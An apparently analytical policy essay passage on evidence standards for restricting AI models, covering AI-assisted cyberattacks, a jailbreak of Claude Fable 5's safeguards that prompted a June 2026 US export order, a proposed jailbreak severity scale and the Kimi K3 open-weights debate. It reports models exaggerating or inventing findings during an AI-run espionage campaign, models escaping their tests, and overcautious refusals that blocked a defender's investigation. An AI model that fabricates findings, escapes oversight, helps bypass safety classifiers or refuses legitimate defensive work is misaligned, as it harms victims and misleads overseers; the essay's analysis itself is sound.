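Lawmakers did learn something by waiting. The harm from sexual deepfakes recurs constantly, so the Center could estimate its scale from eleven days of images, whereas forecasters learned very little from three years without a mass biological attack. Lawmakers could also write a narrower law after seeing the harm. A law written in October 2022 might well have restricted image generators in general, while the 2026 ban targets one abusive function. This is probably the best practical argument for demanding demonstrated harm before restricting a model.

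Sexual deepfakes were restricted only after the people shown in them had been harmed. A single image can devastate the person it shows, even if it does little damage to society as a whole. Euronews cites a study that found that threats to publish such images increase the odds of self-harm and suicide attempts.

Lack of evidence also explains only part of the delay. By June 2023, researchers had shown that people were abusing open models, but the United States took almost two more years to pass its law, and 41 months passed before the European ban applied. Anyone who wants to wait for demonstrated harm has to allow for the time governments then take to act.

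A society can survive that delay when the harm comes in many small incidents. Suppose a type of misuse would cause 100 equal harms, one a month, and a fully effective ban takes effect 41 months after the first. The ban would prevent 59 of them. If the same total harm came in a single event, a ban 41 months later would prevent none of it. The ban might still stop a second disaster, unless the model's weights were public and the next attacker already had a copy.

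## Cyberattacks with AI: from prediction to observed misuse

A sexual deepfake is itself evidence that somebody used AI, but a hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack often can't tell whether the attacker used AI, which model it was, or whether the attack would have succeeded without it. Even so, the evidence on AI-assisted hacking went from forecasts to widespread observed misuse in less than three years.

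### Doubts in 2024 and early 2025

In February 2024 OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It said GPT-4 gave such groups only limited help beyond what public tools without AI already offered. That same month, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open models to be low. In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed hackers were using its Gemini models to speed up routine jobs such as research and fixing code, but said it saw no sign of new abilities.

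These were fair readings of the evidence, but OpenAI and Google could each see only their own users, not people who ran open models themselves.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government agency that advises on computer security. In a May 2025 assessment, it forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Unlike many predictions about AI, this one specified a type of attack, the direction of change and a date, so it could have been proved wrong.

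### Anthropic's two reports of 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Another had used Claude to write ransomware, which he sold for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic said that this seller seemed unable to write the working parts himself. Threat reports rarely claim that a criminal needed AI in this way. But Anthropic inferred this from how he used Claude, and without it he might have hired a programmer or resold somebody else's ransomware.

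In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions per campaign. It also admitted that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them.

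Outside researchers doubted the report almost at once. Some complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders check its account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, refused to believe that hackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open models out of existence.

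The complaint about missing evidence was the strongest of these objections, because Anthropic had an interest in how the story was received and nobody else could read its logs. LeCun's suspicion about motives doesn't show that the account was false, though the campaign involved a closed model and was therefore a poor argument against open ones. Tentler's disbelief is harder to defend now. By November 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike had described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the hacker gave a model very basic instructions and within 90 minutes it had found a way in.

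The figure of 80 to 90 percent is also weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because it measures Claude's share of the work. If a human team could have broken into the same organisations in a few more weeks, Claude made little difference to the outcome, even though it did most of the work.

### The rise in autumn 2026

For much of 2026, the attacks that the NCSC had forecast did not seem to be arriving. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

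Three weeks later the agency published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks beginning in September. Anyone who said in early November that the attacks hadn't happened was repeating the best public information, but was probably already wrong. The delay between the rise and the report was short because breaches are common and companies report them, and it could be much longer for a rarer harm.

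The attackers were using what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a language model carry out an intrusion with little supervision. Developers wrote these programs so that organisations could test their own defences. Attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to the agency, quoted in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The resellers sell access to models they have no right to offer. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, said the firm was following dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI. CyberScoop reports that he said at a hacker conference in November that older models with weak safeguards had worked well enough for many attackers. One example is the open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

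Japan's official statistics show the rise. The country's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access to personal data a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received 303 in September and 830 between 1 and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The October figure is probably an undercount because it leaves out financial and telecommunications companies.

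Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most reported a sharp increase in October, often of 30 to 100 percent. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), which carries the survey, reports that the Israeli firm Sygnia rejected as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. One ransomware gang was so busy that when a victim tried to pay, it asked them to wait. But Sophos and Huntress had no more incidents than a year earlier. Rapid7's count rose 41 percent, but it had been climbing all year, and the number of severe incidents stayed level. These three firms' less dramatic answers are especially credible because security firms profit from alarm.

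The FBI issued an alert on 13 November about one of the frameworks, ARTEX (reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning*, 2026). Criminals had used ARTEX since at least August, and their attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the data of about 67,000 people. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the warning to AI attack tools in general. ("Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order tells US agencies to use for AI.) According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI named no victims or culprits, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA had said that week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks.

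### How much of the harm AI caused

An attacker may use AI without gaining much from it, or may work faster with it without doing any harm he couldn't have done more slowly. The observations support three claims to very different degrees: that attackers use AI, that it helps them, and that it lets them do harm they otherwise couldn't.

| Observation | AI was used | Attacks were faster or more frequent | The harm would not otherwise have happened |
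|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Strong evidence from the company's logs | Plausible, since one man attacked 17 organisations | Claimed for the ransomware seller, but nobody tested it |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Strong evidence, though outsiders couldn't check it | Claimed, but critics doubted how much | No real evidence |
| Japan's breach reports | Suspected in many cases | Strong evidence of more reports | Likely for part of the rise |
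| Survey of 16 firms | The firms' own judgement | Strong evidence at most firms, none at two | Likely for part of the rise, but perhaps not for severe incidents |
| NCSC, November 2026 | Strong evidence from incident reports | Strong evidence of both | Plausible, because the rise followed the new tools |
| FBI, November and December 2026 | Strong evidence from investigations | Some intrusions took under three hours | Suggested by the low skill that ARTEX requires |

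The last column has the weakest evidence because nobody can rerun an attack without the model. Incident counts can partly make up for this. Doctors usually can't say whether smoking caused a particular patient's cancer, but they can estimate how many fewer cases there would be if nobody smoked. At September's rate, Japanese companies would have filed about 162 reports in the first 16 days of October. They filed 830, so about 80 percent of the reports were above the number expected from the earlier rate. At Rapid7, where incidents rose by 41 percent, the excess was about 29 percent of the new total.

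AI may not have caused all of this excess. When hackers break into a contractor, each of its clients may have to file a report, and *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a surge in breaches of that kind. Publicity may also have led companies to look for intrusions they would previously have missed. But AI had probably already raised September's figure, in which case the excess leaves out some of AI's effect.

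The pattern fits AI better than most other explanations. ARTEX came out in July, the FBI dates its misuse to August, and the NCSC dates the British rise to September. Japan's increase was also much larger than the increases most firms reported elsewhere. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* (2026) offers a reason: foreign hackers used to struggle with Japanese, and AI now handles it for them. If so, some Japanese companies were attacked only because of AI. Hackers may also have turned to Japan from other countries, in which case fewer attacks elsewhere would partly offset Japan's increase.

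Some attacks may have happened sooner because of AI but would have happened anyway. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does wide damage but also clears the brush that would have fed later fires. An organisation hacked in 2026 through an old flaw might otherwise have been hacked in 2028, and it will probably now fix the flaw. If this explains much of the rise in breaches, they should eventually fall below their earlier level, but if they stay high, AI has added harm as well as bringing some of it forward.

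### Tracing an attack to a model

A government that wants to restrict a model also has to know which model the attackers used. The FBI can often recognise ARTEX from traces in victims' records, but ARTEX is only the framework, which an attacker can pair with different models. Analysts told CyberScoop that hackers are increasingly building new software for each attack, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools.

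Anthropic traced its cases through its own logs. Tracing is harder when an attacker buys access through a reseller, because the account belongs to someone else, but the requests still pass through the developer's servers. With an open model, the only record may be on the attacker's own machine. In Japan, News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* (2026) could report only the "possible use" of Chinese-developed AI. Governments have tested what the open-weight model Kimi K3 can do, but such tests can't show whether a model was used in a particular attack.

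Suppose, for example, that hackers carry out 100 attacks, 80 with open models and 20 with a closed one. The closed model's developer finds 15 of its 20 in its logs, and police recover the attacker's computer in 4 of the 80 attacks with open models. The published record then contains 15 attacks with the closed model and 4 with open models, even though hackers used open models four times as often.

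People can also see AI attacks where there were none. In mid-November, around the time of the FBI's first alert, outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence that the tool was involved, and officials had traced several of the failures to technical faults. CyberScoop later wrote that some of the outages seemed to come partly from defenders hurriedly patching flaws that AI had found.

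### Old weaknesses found faster

Both sides can cite the NCSC. "None of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", it said, and good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. But it also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability" because they are fast, thorough and cheap to run at scale, as Martin (2026) notes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

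These statements are compatible. If 5 percent of 10,000 organisations have left a well-known flaw open, a group of hackers with time to check 100 of them a year will find about 5 victims. With an AI tool that checks all 10,000, the group will find about 500. Every breach uses an old method and was preventable, but AI has multiplied the harm by a hundred. This is why Casado's definition of marginal risk, which requires a new class of risk, works poorly for hacking.

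The FBI and the NCSC seem to differ on who benefits, but they can both be right because they were describing different threats. The FBI said that ARTEX, a packaged tool, lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had written earlier about finding previously unknown flaws, and tied that danger to "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", in a post reported by The Record. Beginners may now be able to do what skilled criminals did before, while skilled people find new flaws faster.

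Opponents of restriction can fairly say that the remedy is to fix the flaws. Fixing them would stop attackers whatever model they used, and it passes Brooks's test of trying less burdensome measures first. Restricting the next open model would do little to stop criminals who are content with an old one. AI also helps fix flaws. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that the new tools will uncover many flaws for a time, which could expose some organisations before they can respond. As the tools spread, defenders will also use them to find and fix weaknesses.

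Advocates can answer that organisations have had years to fix these flaws and haven't. In their reassuring 2024 analysis, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, because automated defences weren't mature enough to rely on. The assumption looks doubtful for now, though it may still hold in the long run.

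ARTEX also shows that withdrawing a tool late achieves little. Its developer took it down on 8 October, after reports of misuse, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet by late November, of which 7,596, or 90 percent, first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, and news coverage probably attracted new users. Copies of open-weight models likewise stay in circulation after their developers withdraw them.

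The autumn's attacks satisfy a demand for observed misuse, and they are decent evidence that AI caused some of the harm. They are weaker evidence for restricting any particular new model, because the attackers already had models that were good enough and that nobody can recall. They more directly support action against illegal resellers, since developers can still cut off the access those resellers sell. They provide very little evidence of how much worse the attacks would be with an open model far better than the ones criminals used in 2026.

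### How governments responded

Governments mostly responded with measures meant to improve defences without restricting models. The FBI advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, automate their first response to an intrusion, and test their networks more often. Japan's government promised a package of emergency measures. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC called for urgent investment in resilience. Britain had already announced a national system of AI-run defences in July, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* (2026).

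Attacks on the British government and the European Commission didn't change this immediately. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI. Hackers reportedly used ARTEX against the European Commission. By early December, the attacks didn't appear to have persuaded any prominent opponent of restrictions, though a few weeks is a short time for someone to change their mind publicly. The order that took two Claude models offline dates from June, before the rise began. When Newsom's administration recommended an emergency shutdown power in November, it cited models that had escaped from their tests, not criminals who had used models to break into systems.

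## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 18 days. Officials acted on a report that someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Neither the government nor Anthropic publicly claimed that anyone had used the models to do harm. Anthropic, which usually argues for precaution, objected that the evidence was too weak.

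### Eighteen days

Anthropic released both models, which were versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. A person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

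On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main demand, that Anthropic obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

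On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and left Fable 5 restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

### What an "is informed" letter is

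Export controls limit where companies may send goods, software and technical information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, can impose a new control on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The company then needs a licence for the product or customer specified in the letter, and the requirement applies at once, with no period for public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that it does not publish them.

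Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the order as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. When someone abroad uses Claude, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answers are sent to the user. The bureau had treated such remote use as outside its powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the bureau's opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies had relied on when selling cloud software to foreigners. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

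Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but he applied the order's licence requirement to every foreigner. Mayer Brown's lawyers know of no precedent for that, though they think the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. The customer dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court therefore ruled on the order, and federal law gives courts little room to review export controls anyway.

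### Two accounts of one jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous this was and about what happened next.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired a presidential advisory council, gave the government's side on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Newswav's *US Govt's export controls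 on Anthropic tied to safety fix* quotes Sacks describing the jailbreak as "allowing operability of a cyber weapon". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report that officials felt they had "proof" and that one described begging the company for hours to cooperate.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that none of its testers had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. In FOX Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said officials had first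 called with no details and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

Nobody outside the talks can settle who refused what. Anthropic published more about the jailbreak, including the names of the models it had tested for comparison, while the government published no technical findings. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and has advised the government, read Amazon's report and also sided with Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she considered the behaviour essential for people defending their own software. Anthropic had chosen her for the review, so her opinion is not fully independent, but she had no obvious reason to risk her reputation over it.

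Moussouris also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem without weakening the model for defenders. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company admitted that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The quick fix suggests that officials were asking for something possible, but it did make the model less useful, as Moussouris had warned.

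### Anthropic's marginal-risk defence

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It reported that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws as Fable 5. It then asked eight models to reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, and all of them succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

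This is the marginal-risk argument that advocates of open weights use. Kahn describes an open letter in which about 100 security professionals made a similar point. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a lot at stake because it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Anyone with Amazon's report could rerun the comparison, but the report isn't public.

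Even if every result is correct, the tests have a more basic limit, because they compared models only on the simple flaws that Amazon's researchers happened to use. Suppose a large program has 100 flaws. Weaker models can find 60 of them, and Mythos without safeguards can find those 60 and 30 harder ones. If the researchers tried ten of the easier flaws, every model would find all ten and appear equally dangerous. Somebody would have to try the jailbreak on the 30 harder flaws to learn whether it released the extra ability. Anthropic asserted that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it published no results on harder flaws. FOX Business reported the opposite, that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the model's full hacking abilities, but nobody published evidence for that either.

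The company's conclusion is still the more plausible one. Moussouris had read the report, and by her description the technique did not unlock Mythos's unusual ability to find several flaws and combine them into an attack without help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, also agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong before and after the fix, although this too comes from Anthropic's account.

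Sacks had a better argument about consistency. Anthropic had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities and held an earlier version back from wide release. It justified offering Fable 5 to the public by saying that the safeguards kept those abilities out of reach. Once someone had shown a way past the safeguards, it was reasonable to ask Anthropic to demonstrate that the bypass was narrow. This argument supports requesting more tests, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak was a cyber weapon.

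### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because there was no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic proposed a scale at the end of June and published a fuller draft with four criteria in early July, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
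| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Assessors add up the scores to place a jailbreak on one of five levels, from informational to critical, with each level several times more serious than the one below. They can raise the result if they think it is too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. If the score for capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational, however broad or easy to use it is.

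Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw just before then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes good sense for a known flaw that organisations can repair, but less sense when the other "existing tools" are recent AI models that are also dangerous (the moving-baseline problem).

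The scale would also have favoured Anthropic in June. If weaker models could do everything the jailbreak allowed, the capability gain was zero, which would have settled the dispute. A company that drafts a standard just after a dispute has a strong incentive to write one under which it was right. However, the draft also commits Anthropic to criteria under which a jailbreak can be critical before anyone has used it in an attack, so a developer could not dismiss one merely because no victim had come forward. The scale is a guide to how developers should respond and doesn't specify the level at which a government should take a model offline.

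### Acting quickly on thin evidence

The order is easier to defend as a brief precaution than as a judgement that the models were dangerous. Both models were closed, so the government could restore access to them after a short pause for testing.

Suppose an outage does society 1 unit of harm a day, and a serious jailbreak would do 100 units of harm if the models stayed online. An 18-day outage is justified only if there is at least an 18 percent chance that the jailbreak is serious. If tests could settle the question in three days, and the outage continued for the full 18 only if the jailbreak proved serious, that threshold would fall to about 3.5 percent. The figures are invented, but the threshold falls so far because most of the harm from a false alarm comes after tests could have identified it.

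By this reasoning, asking Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for a weekend would have been defensible even if Sacks's account was probably exaggerated. The actual order was much broader and also covered Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 was already limited to trusted partners, who were using it to defend computer systems and lost access for two weeks.

Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a new one, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. If that was the government's standard, the objection is decisive, because a standard that no model can meet is a ban. But according to Sacks, the order punished Anthropic for refusing to fix a known weakness, and developers could meet a requirement to fix known weaknesses. The public can't tell which standard the government applied because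 officials never published one.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" for this reason. Some suspected that officials had acted out of spite. Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This doesn't prove spite, and some of the order's critics shared the officials' concern. But if the danger came from an ability that many models have, restricting only one company's models was a poor way to reduce it.

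### Evidence that nobody else could check

The public learned the letter's contents because reporters obtained copies. The closest to an official defence was testimony to a House committee in July by Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security. Members asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House before the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he replied, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but when pressed on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order.

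The government may have had evidence beyond Amazon's report, such as classified information about foreign hackers. But secret evidence can't persuade anyone outside the government, and other developers can't use it to learn what to avoid.

How the case ended doesn't show who was right. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, from FOX Business, quotes Lutnick as referring to the risks "now presented" by the two models when he withdrew the controls. He may have meant that the new classifier had removed a real danger. It is equally possible that officials had realised the danger was small and wanted to lift the controls without embarrassment.

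The secrecy also strengthened the threat of another order. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models before release. Kessler told the committee that companies that didn't take part in those reviews now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. A company that doesn't know what evidence would trigger an order limiting its models has good reason to accept whatever officials request.

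### A cautious company asks for proof

In 2025 Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. A year later, when the government restricted Fable 5 without proving that it was dangerous, the company complained about the evidence. Anyone who thinks calls for proof are mostly self-interested could reasonably cite this case.

The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair. In its June statement, Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had already published an essay, quoted by Rozenshtein, that called for a government power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The June order had no published outside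 assessment and no such protection.

Anthropic's argument about weaker models is harder to reconcile with its usual caution, because it relies on a rule-in standard. The difference from 2025 is partly that adding safeguards to a model customers can still use is much less disruptive than withdrawing it from hundreds of millions of people, and it's consistent to ask for stronger evidence before a more drastic step. But any developer facing a restriction could make the same argument, including the open-weight developers whose models Anthropic's policies would burden most.

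### Congress asks for a standard

Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, asked what "evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. These questions closely match Anthropic's defence, but a government would need the answers even if the company was wrong.

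On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff, wrote to Lutnick and five other officials. In the letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns. They wanted Congress and the administration to write a public framework into law, and requested answers to nine questions within 30 days. They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates unacceptable risk, and how a company could present technical evidence in its defence or appeal.

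The senators also worried that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that a Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the June order, which is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons. Their stronger example was Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model because safeguards meant to block hackers also made American models refuse too many of its requests.

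The senators appear to have received no public reply. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but chose not to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

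Members of both parties in Congress introduced an alternative in July, a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in. Because the proposed test is what a system can do, the department could act before a catastrophe, but it would still need a way to decide how much evidence of that ability is enough.

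## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute over open weights

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that two independent indexes ranked it second and third among the world's models. People could use it only through Moonshot's own service until 27 July, when the company published the weights, and after that nobody could withdraw the model.

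Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish K3's weights. Within days of the launch, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that publishing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computers.

### An accusation of theft

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government were again considering limits on Chinese models. Officials had discussed four such measures in 2025. One would have made American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Another would have put Chinese AI companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Colleagues who opposed regulation had stopped all four.

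Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a technique called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. But in the same week the administration defended open weights, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Its public complaint was about theft, and whether a model was copied doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

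### The industry letter

On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft led the effort and the list grew to 235 signers. The signers ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" over an assumption that closed systems are safer.

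They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them, and that other people's modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They don't explain how protections introduced only after demonstrated harm would work on a model that nobody can recall.

The signers' main answer is that open models strengthen defence. They argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks, and that many teams studying an open model can find and fix its weaknesses. They cite no studies or figures for this, and rely on the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

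That comparison is only partly convincing. People who run an open-source program want its flaws repaired, and the same is true of flaws that hurt an open model's own users, such as a weakness that lets outsiders hijack it. But some users want to misuse a model's abilities. If researchers find that an open model helps hackers, the hackers have no reason to switch to a safer version.

The signers could have cited a better example from the same month, Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that after Claude refused much of the work, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from Z.ai, on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face said this took hours, when it would usually take days.

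The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse. A closed model with looser safeguards for verified defenders might also have met that need, though Hugging Face would have had to send sensitive data to another company. One investigation can't show whether defenders gain more than attackers, who were also using cheap open models by that autumn.

### Amodei's reply

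Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in a company statement on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

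He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing before release. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He wrote that whether open models add risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

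Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model could quickly help someone use widely available materials to turn a pandemic virus into a weapon. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

This is plausible, but Amodei offered no measurements either. The pre-release testing he recommends can show how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country could develop a vaccine and deliver it to everyone.

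### Can a bad test result stop a release?

Both sides support testing, and neither wants to ban all open-weight models. They disagree about whether a test result can justify restricting a model before it has harmed anyone.

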